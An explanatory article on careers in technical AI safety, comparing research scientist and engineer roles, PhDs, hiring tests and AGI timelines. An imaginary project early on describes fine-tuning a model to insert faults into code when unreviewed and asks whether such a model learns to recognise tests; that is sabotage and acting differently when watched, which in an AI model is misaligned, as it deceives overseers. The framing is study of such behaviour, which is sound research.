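# Research engineering or research science: career advice for AI safety since 2018

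## The two jobs and the people who advise on them

Technical AI safety is research on how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by pursuing something their makers did not intend or through misuse. Its researchers work at AI companies, universities and small nonprofits. Many are either research scientists, who develop research questions, design experiments and draw conclusions, or research engineers, who write the code, run the experiments and build the infrastructure needed to test research ideas.

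The jobs call for different preparation. Scientists often have a PhD, which takes four to six years according to *AI safety technical research*, a career review by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free advice on doing good through one's career. Google DeepMind's 2026 advertisement for an engineer on its safety team, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind*, required at least a bachelor's degree (or equivalent practical experience), three years of software or machine-learning work, and some time working with research teams. A graduate entering the field therefore has to pick a direction early, and since about 2018 experienced people have given newcomers quite different advice on which to choose.

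### Who does what on one project

In advertising for research engineers, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has given the sample task of training language models to subvert its own safety techniques and seeing how well they do it. A team might run a similar project to find out whether ordinary safety training removes a bad behavior that a model has learned to hide.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, over many examples until its outputs score well on some measure. Fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training that gives an already capable model a narrower behaviour. Compute is the processor time, mostly on specialised chips, that both use. In a 2022 hiring post, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI company, described the usual order as training a model to predict text from the internet, then fine-tuning it into an agent that does useful tasks,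 with human judgements as the standard.

On the imaginary project, the research scientist starts from the question. She decides that the team will plant the habit by fine-tuning a model to put faults in the programs it writes whenever a request suggests that nobody will review the code. She also decides what would count as an answer. Any model writes some faulty code, so she wants a comparison model fine-tuned the same way but without the planted faults. If safety training brings the first model down to the fault rate of the second, the habit may be gone, or the model may have learned to recognise a test. She has to think of both explanations, design an experiment that separates them, and decide how much the paper can claim.

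The research engineer generates several thousand faulty programs to train on, writes the training script, builds the grader that checks whether a program contains a planted fault, and repeats the procedure under different settings. On the second day he notices that the grader counts every program that crashes as sabotage, an error that would have given the team a striking but false result.

A software engineer works on the infrastructure that experiments run on. She maintains the framework that spreads a model too large for one chip over many, and she reorganises the shared code so that the next experiment takes an afternoon to set up instead of a week. She may know little about machine learning. In 2022 DeepMind did not ask its software engineers for machine learning experience, though it did want people who had written high-performance code and worked in large codebases with many others.

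Advisers also distinguish research leads from research contributors, terms that describe a person's role in a project, whatever their job title. 80,000 Hours says that leads propose projects, manage a team and set direction, while contributors focus on carrying out the research. Charlie Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a guide that many later advisers drew on, makes the same distinction based on what employers expect. Employers expect leads to add value mainly by choosing good projects, and contributors mainly by executing projects quickly. Rogers-Smith says a lead needs moderate programming skill and strong research taste, which he defines as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. A contributor needs strong programming skill and moderate research taste. He adds that the two activities can't be completely separated, since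 a lead who can't execute and a contributor who can't choose a next step will both struggle.

The scientist usually leads and the engineer contributes, as in the example, but there are plenty of exceptions. DeepMind wrote that its research engineers "can and do propose and lead projects", and pointed to a paper on which one of them was last author, the place that usually goes to the senior person. In April 2022 Rogers-Smith could name ten people without PhDs who were doing a lead's work and seemed to him clearly worth funding. OpenAI and Anthropic gave scientists and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", and at small organisations one person often does both jobs. *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a widely read blog post from the broader machine-learning industry, attributes the difference in titles mainly to bureaucracy. The distinction still matters to someone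 planning the next five years, because the two kinds of skill take time to learn and people learn them in different places.

### Empirical and theoretical research

The imaginary project is empirical safety research, in which the team learns by running experiments on existing machine-learning systems. Theoretical safety research is mathematical or conceptual work on systems that may not exist yet. A theorist who cared about concealed habits might ask what it means for a model to conceal something, and whether any training method could be guaranteed to remove it. The output would be a definition, a proof, or a counterexample to someone else's proposal. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out a well-known real example, the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get an AI system to report honestly what it knows.

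Theoretical work happens mostly in documents, with "maybe a little bit of programming", as Rogers-Smith puts it. It is also harder to check. A team can learn from a failed experiment within hours, whereas a theorist can follow a bad path for a long time, so Rogers-Smith asks for exceptional judgement in theorists. In 2022, members of DeepMind's alignment team often tested an idea by abstract argument before building anything. This let them move faster, but they admitted that it gave them less useful feedback from reality.

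The choice between scientist and engineer hardly comes up in theoretical work, because engineers have little to do there. When Rogers-Smith wrote, the only organisation he knew of that hired contributors for theory was Christiano's Alignment Research Center. So an adviser's view of how much the field needs engineers depends in part on how much of safety research the adviser thinks should be experimental, and people in the field disagree about that too.

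### Bottlenecks and the value of one more person

Much of the advice consists of claims about a bottleneck, the input whose shortage limits what a field can produce. For example, a team might have five scientists, who can each design four worthwhile experiments a month, and one engineer, who can build and run six. The team designs twenty experiments a month but finishes only six. A second engineer would double its output to twelve, while a sixth scientist would not increase it.

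If the same team had four engineers, they could run twenty-four experiments, enough to complete all twenty designs. A fifth engineer would have no extra work, while a sixth scientist would raise the output by four. Every experiment still needs both jobs, so neither has become more important in general, but the value of one more person in each has changed. Economists call this the marginal value, and it is what a newcomer needs to know. The average is misleading because the first team's six finished experiments come to 1.2 per scientist, yet another scientist would have added none.

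Real teams are less rigid than this, because scientists can write code and engineers have ideas. Advisers rarely put numbers on their claims. One exception is Rohin Shah, who leads the safety team at Google DeepMind and in February 2025 called people "by far our biggest resource bottleneck". In a footnote he guessed that increasing the number of people by any percentage below 25 would have about ten times the impact of increasing compute by the same percentage. Beyond that, he warned, a team can grow so fast that an extra person makes things worse. Shah was recruiting when he made this guess, and it compares equal percentages, which may cost very different sums. It also groups engineers and scientists together, though Shah said that the first round of hiring that year would lean towards engineers.

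Bottlenecks vary between organisations and over time. Shah's team had Google's chips, and a university group with twice the talent but only a handful of processors would have answered differently. A shortage in 2021 may also have ended by the time a student who trained to fill it finishes a degree. The value of a post also depends on who takes it. *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, written by a research lead, measures personal fit against the "median marginal person", the typical extra recruit whom the newcomer has to outdo.

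### The advisers and their interests

80,000 Hours has published more on this choice than anyone else. It is free to readers and funded by donations. Open Philanthropy (2017), a large charitable funder, recommended a grant of $1,125,000 to it in May of that year, partly to hire staff and expand marketing. The funder renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026) and remains the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had narrowed its main focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work, and had restarted a headhunting service. These aims give it a clear interest in persuading people to enter the field. It has much less reason to care which of the two jobs they take, so its advice on that choice deserves more trust.

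Other advice comes from working researchers who post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or on LessWrong, an older site about reasoning that hosted much of the early debate on AI risk. *AGI safety career advice* is a typical example. Anyone can post on these sites and nobody checks posts before they appear, but readers catch errors in the comments. The authors are people who succeeded in the field, since someone who spent six years on a PhD and then failed to find a safety job seldom writes a guide. The better authors describe their own background and its limits. The research lead just quoted, who works at the small nonprofit Timaeus, mentions a PhD in combinatorics and some years at startups, and warns that the advice reflects experience of small organisations only.

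Training programmes advise by what they teach and whom they admit. The largest is MATS, a nonprofit whose autumn 2026 fellows do ten weeks of research under mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere, with $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for compute. By its own count, 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, but this figure does not measure how many would have done so without the programme. Kidd, who speaks for the programme, describes it as well funded by Coefficient Giving, so the same donor supports both the leading career adviser and the leading training programme. MATS also gains if people come to see a short apprenticeship as a fair substitute for part of a PhD.

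Employers also give career advice. In November 2021 Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. He wrote that a shortage of engineers was holding back the company's safety work and that several other organisations felt the same. When he shared the post with a mailing list, he called it a "long-form pitch for the role". It was a recruitment advertisement, and readers also took it as career advice. One software engineer commented that he had not known whether to aim for scientist or engineer and was now leaning towards engineer. A year later Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) extended the claim to web developers, designers and product managers. Ought was building an AI research assistant named Elicit at the time.

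The employers may still be right. A hiring manager knows better than anyone which jobs stay unfilled, and Jones had no obvious motive to ask for engineers if he needed scientists. But he knew most about one company's shortage in one year, so such posts are good evidence about the employer and weaker evidence about the field.

The advisers also rely on each other's work. Rogers-Smith adapted his list of roles from Shah, who was hiring for DeepMind. 80,000 Hours based much of its review on Rogers-Smith's guide, and Shah was one of three people it thanked for reviewing the text. Agreement among Shah, Rogers-Smith and 80,000 Hours on what a research lead is should therefore count as close to a single opinion.

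### The field around 2017

In 2010, by Shah's account, the study of AGI safety consisted of little more than two institutes: the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. By 2017 there were a few more. OpenAI had started in 2015, DeepMind had had an AGI safety team since 2016, and Stuart Russell had opened a centre at the University of California, Berkeley. There doesn't seem to be a reliable head count for 2017. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people (range 76 to 536) did technical work on existential risk from AI in 2022, and the 2017 total was presumably well below that.

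Much of what these people did was theoretical. Researchers at the Berkeley institute, for instance, worked on logical uncertainty, the problem of how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, which gave engineers very little to build. Jones wrote that before large language models the field "could only make predictions about what might go wrong", and that experiments became possible only afterwards. This is a fair description of where most of the effort went, but he exaggerated, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were already training simulated robots on human preferences in 2017.

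A newcomer who asked in 2017 how to begin would usually have heard that the first step was a PhD in machine learning, at the best department that would take them. This advice fitted the field, because universities and DeepMind offered a large share of the good research posts and generally wanted applicants with a PhD. The early pieces that 80,000 Hours still highlights in its archive include a reading syllabus from August 2016 and Richard Batty's review of machine-learning PhDs from June 2017. A guide for engineers followed only in November 2018.

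## The case for a PhD and a research career

The case for a PhD rests on how hard it is to learn to lead research. *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (Gleave, 2020) divided technical work into four skills: software engineering, turning a research idea into a working model, choosing research directions, and theory. Gleave, a PhD candidate at Berkeley who had also interviewed people for engineering jobs, thought a strong software engineer could usually learn to build models. He thought learning to choose directions took a lot of time and required working with experienced researchers, either on a PhD or in an industrial lab. Many organisations also still required the degree, so he encouraged most people who wanted to do research to get one.

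### What a student learns

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, a later post by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes the strongest version of the argument. It mainly reflects the views of Gleave, who by then ran FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research. People learn to find and judge research ideas only by running projects and seeing which fail. Gleave estimates that testing one idea can easily take six months, whereas an experienced mentor should sense at once whether it is promising. A student who learned only from her own results would get about ten lessons in a five-year PhD. If she also took an idea to a good supervisor every week, she would get some 250 more, along with the reasons for each judgment.

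Other jobs tend to offer either research freedom or mentorship, but not both. An engineer at a company works beside experienced people but mostly carries out ideas a manager has chosen. An independent researcher chooses her own ideas but usually has nobody to correct her, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. A good PhD offers both, and supervisors have a reason to help because universities judge them partly by how their students do. It also comes with three to five years of funding, enough to try two or more ambitious lines of research.

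Gleave acknowledges that a PhD is not the best preparation for most jobs in AI safety, and that someone who wants to be an excellent research contributor will learn faster as an engineer on a great team. He also says a PhD does very little to teach students to judge whether a result would matter for safety. A supervisor's 250 verdicts may mostly concern what will work and what a conference will accept. Students have to learn to judge importance for safety elsewhere, for example through internships with safety teams or at workshops.

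Readers raised harsher objections in the comments. One wrote that many supervisors teach bad methods and some push students towards fraud. Another, who had a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that students spend less than 1 per cent of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. In the replies to Gleave and colleagues, Gleave agreed that such supervisors exist and advised students to question a group's current members before joining. He still thought that even a PhD under a mediocre supervisor teaches useful habits, such as comparing a result with a baseline (like the comparison model in the imaginary project on planted faults), repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. Gleave says he often finds these habits missing in safety researchers who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring, though he gives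 no count.

### How the standard advice changed

An older 80,000 Hours review repeated the usual 2017 advice to start with a machine-learning PhD, since universities and DeepMind were likely to require one. It recommended engineering as a good alternative for people who did not want to be research scientists, but noted that engineers had less influence over research goals.

In its current review, first posted in July 2023, 80,000 Hours still calls a PhD "practically the default", but only for people who want to become research leads. It says contributors can often build their skills better in a software or machine-learning job, and that some of them later become leads. It still considers lead roles "probably higher-impact in general", but says personal fit probably matters more than the choice of role.

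The change fits how AI labs were hiring. By the time Gleave's post appeared, commenters were reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without PhDs, and that DeepMind was becoming more flexible. As fewer employers require the degree, the case for it depends more on what it teaches.

80,000 Hours also points out that the vast majority of research leads have PhDs, but this is weaker evidence for the value of the degree than it seems. Many of today's leads trained when the best employers required a PhD, so they would have one whether or not it taught them much. Admissions also favour people who can already do research. According to 80,000 Hours, getting into a top-20 machine-learning programme probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Gleave concedes that this selection may explain much of why most PhD students he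 has known became fine researchers. None of these advisers compares equally promising people who did and did not do a PhD, which would be needed to settle the question.

### Jan Leike's advice in 2018

Jan Leike, then a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team, gave a different reason for the PhD in an interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). His team wanted to hire more people with a machine-learning PhD or equivalent experience, but too few of them cared about safety. He thought this shortage was much larger than the shortage of money or of logicians for the theoretical work in Berkeley.

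He was less attached to the degree than his advice suggests. He called it "a package of a number of related skills" and said that the skills were what employers cared about. Some people got similar experience from Google Brain's residency, and others started a PhD and left halfway for a company. Research engineers did not strictly need a PhD, provided they coded very well and followed the research. But he had seen people try to become independent safety researchers early on, and they tended not to succeed. He thought newcomers were generally in too much of a hurry to work on safety and should spend longer building skills.

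Like Jones at Anthropic three years later, Leike was recruiting for one team. His advice about skills should stay useful longer than his advice about the shortage, because it doesn't depend on who is hiring.

### Who should do one

Leike looked for people who think about unsolved questions in their spare time, get obsessed with puzzles and can explain a new idea clearly. He added that undergraduate degrees instead select for learning quickly what others already understand. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had told the same podcast that the way to test one's fit for research was to reimplement recent papers quickly and see whether it was fun. Leike thought this put too much weight on implementation, which at DeepMind was largely the engineers' job.

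Catherine Olsson left a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University after three years and joined OpenAI as a software engineer. She was working at Google Brain when Wiblin and Harris (2018) interviewed her and Daniel Ziegler for *PhD or programming?*. Ziegler had left a Stanford PhD for an engineering job at OpenAI, and both said they were learning more at work than they would have as students.

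Olsson said she was unhappy for a long time and didn't know why, since she had a good lab, a good project and the right skills. She later blamed solitary work, slow feedback and the lack of anything she wanted to change in the world. Curiosity alone was not enough for her. She now thinks a PhD goes much better for someone who arrives with a clear goal, even if the goal later changes. She compared the degree to a hacker space, a shared workshop full of tools, where people who come without a project just plug parts together instead of building something.

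Olsson also advised against going straight from an undergraduate degree to a PhD, because doctoral students, unlike undergraduates, have to set their own assignments and deadlines. She doesn't think people are simply born able or unable to work this way. Anyone can find out beforehand how well they work without instructions, for example on a side project or in a job that leaves a fifth of the week unplanned. Her own doctorate was in another field, so her experience is better evidence about the working conditions of a PhD than about training in machine learning.

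Those conditions are hard on many students. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a German doctorate in AI safety, describes long projects without feedback, supervisors who are not expert in the student's topic, and papers that reviewers reject for poor reasons. Gleave agrees that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad. He suspects that independent researchers and staff at some safety nonprofits fare no better, because trying to do something new with little feedback is stressful anywhere. He enjoyed his own PhD and advises people who are unsure to spend some time in an academic group first.

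Gleave also thinks the best option on one path usually beats the typical option on another. For example, a machine-learning engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better off than a student on a low-ranked programme where nobody works on safety.

### The objection about time

The main objection to a PhD is that it takes too long. In a forum question titled *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam wrote that recent progress had led them to see a roughly 50% chance of human-level AI within 15 years. People in the field call such estimates "timelines". The student had planned to do a safety-related PhD and then work as a research scientist. Engineering now looked attractive because it seemed to need much less preparation, though the student enjoyed research more.

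80,000 Hours tells people considering a PhD that their choice doesn't depend much on AI timelines, because choosing a path that suits them probably matters more than avoiding any delay. It also says that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, that students can do useful research during a PhD, and that they can drop out fairly easily if the outlook changes.

In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Alex Lawsen (2023), one of its advisers, estimated how much a delay reduces the value of a career. He used forecasts from the site Metaculus, which gave a 91 per cent chance that AGI had not already arrived by the site's definition and a 41 per cent chance that it would arrive more than six years later. If work after AGI is worthless, someone who waits six years keeps 41/91 of the value of a career, or about 45 per cent. The wait is then worthwhile if it makes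 the person a little more than twice as effective. Lawsen warned against trusting the forecasts and thought the true uncertainty was wider.

His critics replied that early work is worth more than late work. One commenter estimated that the safety community would still be growing by 10 to 20 per cent a year when the danger arrived, which would make community-building work worth 10 to 20 per cent more if it were done a year sooner. Some research steps must also happen in order, so a hundred people working for one year achieve much less than ten people working for ten. Lawsen answered that a PhD removes a person's least experienced years of work instead of delaying every year. Research leads may also become more valuable as more juniors who need direction join a field.

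### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the disagreement depends on the number of useful years remaining. An engineer prepares for half a year and then produces 1 unit of useful safety work a year. A PhD student produces 0.4 units a year for five years and then, as a research lead, 2 units a year. After five years the engineer has produced 4.5 units and the student 2, and the student needs another two and a half years to catch up. The PhD therefore leads to more total work only if more than 7.5 useful years remain.

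Not every graduate becomes a lead. If half do and the others produce 1 unit a year like the engineer, the average graduate produces 1.5 units a year, half a unit more than the engineer. The PhD then needs 10 years to break even. The table shows the break-even point, in years from the start, when one other assumption changes.

| Assumption | Every graduate leads | Half of graduates lead |
|---|---|---|
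| As above | 7.5 | 10 |
| Student first spends a year as a research assistant, producing 0.4 units | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| Research during the PhD produces 0.8 units a year | 5.5 | 6 |
| Work is worth 10 per cent more for each year sooner it comes | 8.6 | 14.2 |
| Work is worth 20 per cent more for each year sooner it comes | 11.2 | never |

The extra year is realistic, since 80,000 Hours says applicants may well need a year or two as research assistants to get the publications and references. The value of a student's own research matters more. 80,000 Hours thinks that with a good mentor and topic it could match or beat what the same person would do elsewhere early in a career. If so, the time a PhD takes is barely an objection. A student whose topic has nothing to do with safety would do much worse, producing less than the 0.4 units assumed here.

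### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 (The Decoder, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*). In July, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first fully general one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among forecasters with strong track records, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming that it arrives before 2100. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating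 progress.

If useful human work ends on the forecast date, a student who starts a PhD in autumn 2026 needs that date to be spring 2034 or later to match an engineer's output, or autumn 2036 or later if only half of graduates lead. Clark's forecast and both Metaculus dates therefore favour the engineer, and the institute's dates favour the PhD by a wide margin. Over the Amsterdam student's 15 years, the PhD produces 22 units, or 17 if half of graduates lead, and the engineer produces 14.5.

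Forecasters don't claim to know the exact date, however. A commenter on Gleave's post pointed out that AGI within ten years could mean AGI next year, and concluded that anyone who expects it within ten years may need to start research at once. In the invented example, though, uncertainty favors the PhD. The PhD student falls at most 2.5 units behind, if AGI arrives on graduation day, while the possible gain grows with every later year. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, the PhD wins on average once the median is about three years away, or just under five if only half of graduates lead. With a median of ten years, the PhD produces about 22 units on average and the engineer 14.

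This supports 80,000 Hours' claim that uncertainty makes delay less harmful, but only if late work is worth as much as early work. If work is worth 10 per cent more for each year earlier it is done, the required medians rise to about five and fourteen years. The later Metaculus date, six years away, then favours the PhD only for someone who can count on becoming a lead. Someone who agrees with Clark would do better to take the engineering job in either case, so timelines matter a great deal for that person.

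A student can also start a PhD and leave. In the example, a student who quits after two years and takes half a year to find an engineering job ends up 1.2 units behind someone who went straight into engineering. That is a modest loss for finding out whether research suits her, but people often stay too long. The person who quit the German doctorate had planned from the outset to review the choice later, and thinks many more students should leave. Olsson would have left after two years, but her university was strict about leaves of absence, and she spent a third year trying to make it work.

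## The case for becoming an engineer

Daniel Ziegler went on leave from his machine learning PhD at Stanford after two weeks. He had studied computer science at MIT, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose data, but he had done hardly any machine learning before Stanford accepted him. Once there, he saw how much he would have to learn before he could do useful research. He also had no idea for a safety project that he thought would make a big difference, and at the same time he had a medical scare, which proved to be a false alarm. By May 2018 he was a research engineer on OpenAI's safety team, and that November 80,000 Hours presented his career change as a fast route that others could copy.

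### Six weeks of preparation

Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that he spent a couple of months on small projects before he settled on engineering. He then asked Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. Amodei sent him a colleague's list of about fifty key papers in deep reinforcement learning and told him to read them and implement some. In deep reinforcement learning, a many-layered neural network learns by trial and error to earn a high score, for example in a video game.

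Catherine Olsson described what he did next in *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a step-by-step guide she wrote for 80,000 Hours to go with the podcast. Ziegler and a housemate got through 20 to 30 of the papers in about six weeks, reading each for an hour and a half and discussing it for half an hour, or 40 to 60 hours in all. They spent most of the remaining time on code, and in some weeks they worked 12 hours a day. They programmed a handful of algorithms from two families. In Q-learning, the network learns to estimate how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. Policy-gradient methods directly raise the probability of moves that turned out well. Each algorithm took two to ten days, and they tested it on easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, before moving on to Atari games.

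One bug in their version of PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, took them a week. The program kept settling too early on a few moves. It was supposed to earn a bonus for varying its choices, so they turned the bonus up as far as it would go. Nothing changed, which meant the bonus wasn't connected to the learning. The cause was a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, that failed to pass on the signal used to adjust the network. Their program also scored well below OpenAI's published version of PPO until they copied small details of how that version processed the game's images, which made more difference than fixing real bugs had.

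Olsson thought machine learning was not especially hard but was often very frustrating. A programmer can usually trace ordinary software to the line where a number goes wrong, but a badly trained network has no such line. A couple of good software engineers had done trials on OpenAI's safety team and found they disliked this kind of work. Ziegler, like Amodei, recommended replicating a paper as a test, and thought a couple of days would show most people whether they could stand the work.

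He expected most people to need longer than six weeks. His own knowledge was still shaky at the end, and he had glossed over some of the basics in his interviews. He had also been able to afford the time off, he had a housemate to work with, and the man who ran the team had told him what to learn. Olsson said that OpenAI would not have been hiring rapidly if she had left her PhD in a different year. Wiblin acknowledged that two successes were a biased sample.

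80,000 Hours advertised the episode by comparing Ziegler's six weeks with the six years his PhD might have taken. This overstates the advantage of engineering, because Ziegler already had a computer science degree and had done some research, and he said he would have hoped to do useful safety work during the PhD as well.

### What the job had over the PhD

Ziegler also preferred engineering because an engineer can rely on other people's judgement about which research matters. He compared the safety teams, decided that OpenAI's approach was the most promising, and joined without having to invent his own. He thought that in a PhD he would have needed a good while to find a question he believed in.

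He was also useful almost at once. As the team's first research engineer, he took over programming that two of its researchers, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, had been doing. This gave them more time to design their schemes for learning from human feedback.

Both guests felt better equipped for a PhD after working in industry than when they had first tried one. Olsson suggested building software for researchers for a year or so to find out which problems are worth several years of work. Charlie Rogers-Smith was more cautious in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*. He wrote that engineering does little for a PhD application, because admission depends on publications and reference letters. Research experience, on the other hand, looks good to employers hiring engineers, as long as the topic isn't too theoretical. He therefore advised undecided people to do research first.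 For them, his reasoning seems better, because it is based on what admissions committees and employers look for.

### What the 2018 guide asked for

Olsson's list of entry requirements was short. For software jobs on safety teams, she listed a bachelor's degree in a technical subject or comparable experience, the ability to pass a software engineering interview at Google, an interest in AI safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Anyone who met these requirements could apply straight away. For jobs that involved machine learning, she added a few months of study.

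She expected the main part of that study, implementing and debugging algorithms, to take at least 200 hours of focused work, which is five weeks full time or twenty weeks at ten hours a week. She based the figure on people who had already made the move. She advised readers to pick one branch of machine learning that mattered to the lab they wanted to join, read a few dozen of its key papers and reimplement the foundational algorithms. She told them not to attempt original research, and not to worry yet about whether the work related to safety.

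Her most useful advice was probably to write down a study plan and send it to the team. Newcomers tended to set themselves enormous reading lists, and she thought someone on the team could often cut half or two-thirds of the items. The people she most often saw fail wanted to "get good at ML" in general, so they read a great deal and ended up prepared for no particular job.

The demand she described was real but small. OpenAI's safety team had about six people in autumn 2018. Its second research engineer had arrived two weeks before the interview, and another was due the week after. Olsson's examples of vacancies came from six organisations, one of which, Google AI, had no dedicated safety team.

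### Problems that engineers could not help with

Olsson said that only some safety problems were ready for engineers. Her example was research on adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause a computer to mislabel them. Researchers in that area agreed on the questions, the tools and what counted as progress, so a competent engineer who knew TensorFlow and could read papers could contribute new attacks and defences.

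Olsson called questions that had no agreed method yet "pre-paradigm", after Thomas Kuhn's account of how sciences develop. She said that hiring software engineers would not solve them. They needed productive researchers, and in her view there is no reliable way to find a first method. So the case for engineers depends on how much of AI safety has a working method at a given time, and on whether that method addresses the right problem. Olsson thought the standard approach in her own area was beginning to show weaknesses, since few real attackers would change every pixel of a picture by a tiny amount. Engineers can be productive for years in a field like that without making people much safer.

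Gleave wrote in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research* that the field was short of both experienced researchers and research engineers. He reported that most industry groups he had spoken to slightly preferred additional researchers, but would rather hire a great engineer than an average researcher. The document's last update is listed as 6 July 2020, but it mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so he must have edited parts of it later. His report is second-hand and gives no numbers, but it draws on several employers and suggests that engineers were in demand, though not the scarcest people in the field, before large language models came to dominate it.

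### Jones's argument from GPT-3

By November 2021, Jones thought AI safety was short of engineers. His argument in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* started from GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in May 2020 that could do a surprisingly wide range of tasks. Jones thought it plausible that GPT-3 already had some of the faults people feared in future systems, and that learning to fix them there would help later, though he did not think GPT-3 itself was the threat. He therefore thought safety research had become experimental.

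Experiments on a model of that kind need a lot of custom software. Jones estimated that the projects ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. AI safety work had not required programs of that size before 2020, so few people in the field had learned to handle them, and Anthropic's recruiters ran into this shortage. Every engineer at the company had been a great software engineer before moving into safety. According to Jones, the new hire who had most excited his colleagues was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

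If Jones is right about the code, the conclusion follows for teams that study the largest models, but less clearly for others. When DeepMind advertised for two safety teams in 2022, one worked mostly on large language models, while many of the other's projects used smaller models and were less of an engineering challenge. Some work on GPT-3 also called for researchers. *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* advertised one engineering post and one research post. Jones also said that the field should never consist only of experiments.

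Jones's post was also a recruitment advertisement, so its claim about the field needs confirmation from someone else. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added an update to Olsson's guide saying that AI safety's need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that engineers needed to know less about AI safety than the guide implied. But its evidence for the greater need was a link to Jones's post, so a reader who came across both could easily have counted one employer's opinion twice. Jones had also sent readers who wanted to improve their skills to 80,000 Hours' guide to software engineering.

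Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind later gave better support in an interview with Wiblin. He said that adding safety features to Gemini, Google's main AI model, means working within hundreds of interacting constraints, so one change has unpredictable effects elsewhere. This raises the demand for software engineering relative to machine-learning research, although he still valued research taste. Like Jones, Shah hires for his team, but he works for a different company and needs engineers to get safety measures into a product rather than to make experiments possible.

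### Why good programmers were scarce

A commenter on Jones's post was surprised to hear of a shortage of engineers, because most people at effective altruism meetups in Boston and the Bay Area seemed to be software engineers already. Jones gave three reasons for the shortage. Many of these engineers did not know that safety teams wanted them, which his post was meant to fix. Many also had the wrong skills, lacking experience with numerical computing and distributed systems (programs that run across many machines at once) more than they lacked machine learning. Finally, Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers".

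These reasons have different consequences for a newcomer. If engineers hadn't heard about the jobs, a popular post would do much to end the shortage, and someone who started retraining afterwards would be too late. Missing skills are a better reason to retrain, since people can learn distributed systems at an ordinary technology company. But if the company will accept only exceptional programmers, jobs can stay unfilled despite a large supply of good ones, and another average applicant would not reduce the shortage.

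Employers also shrank the pool with their location rules. Anthropic wanted people to spend at least a quarter of each month in San Francisco, and Jones admitted that this "certainly loses us some talent". DeepMind required its recruits to live in London. One reader guessed that 90 per cent of the interested people who lived elsewhere would refuse to move, and Shah replied that the team did lose a lot of potential talent but gained from working in person. These teams still faced a shortage, but because they could have reduced it by changing their policies, it is weaker evidence that capable engineers are scarce worldwide.

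Another commenter asked why the engineers had to care about AI safety, when Anthropic would presumably attract talented people who didn't. Jones's post is not quite consistent on this. He opened by saying that the company lacked "aligned" engineers, people who shared its aims, but later listed caring about safety among the nice-to-have qualities and said that some of his colleagues had only one or none of them. How much this limited hiring matters, because an employer that doesn't require concern for safety can recruit from the whole software industry.

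### The hiring tests

Jones gave engineers a test to try on themselves: given a few weeks, could they add a feature to one of the big machine-learning libraries, or repair a serious fault in it? He chose this test because he and his colleagues did very similar work all day, so anyone who could get a change accepted into PyTorch, a widely used library, could probably do the same with Anthropic's code. He also liked to ask people for their thoughts on AI and the future, and hoped for a nuanced answer.

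Readers found the word "great" vague, and one objected that an engineer can be great without being able to make quick changes to a machine-learning library. Jones replied that he and several other engineers had tried hard to define the quality and failed. They wanted a level of tacit skill, and being able to write such a pull request was the best description they had.

In 2022, DeepMind's rough test for research engineers was whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. It expected competition for the jobs but wrote that people often overestimated its requirements. It did not expect applicants to have read hundreds of posts and papers on alignment.

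Redwood Research, a small safety organisation, had a third test. A staff member told Rogers-Smith that anyone who could program a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, should probably already be talking to Redwood.

The tests favor different people. Someone who has spent ten years on databases might pass Jones's test after a month or two but not know how to reproduce a paper, while a recent graduate like Ziegler might reproduce the paper but get lost in a million lines of code. Rogers-Smith cautioned that the pull request test describes people whom Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in their first week. Someone who fails it today might still pass in a year. 80,000 Hours is similarly encouraging in its current career review. It says that strong software engineers could apply for contributor roles "right now", even without a background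 in machine learning, though it adds that such a background helps.

### How long the preparation takes

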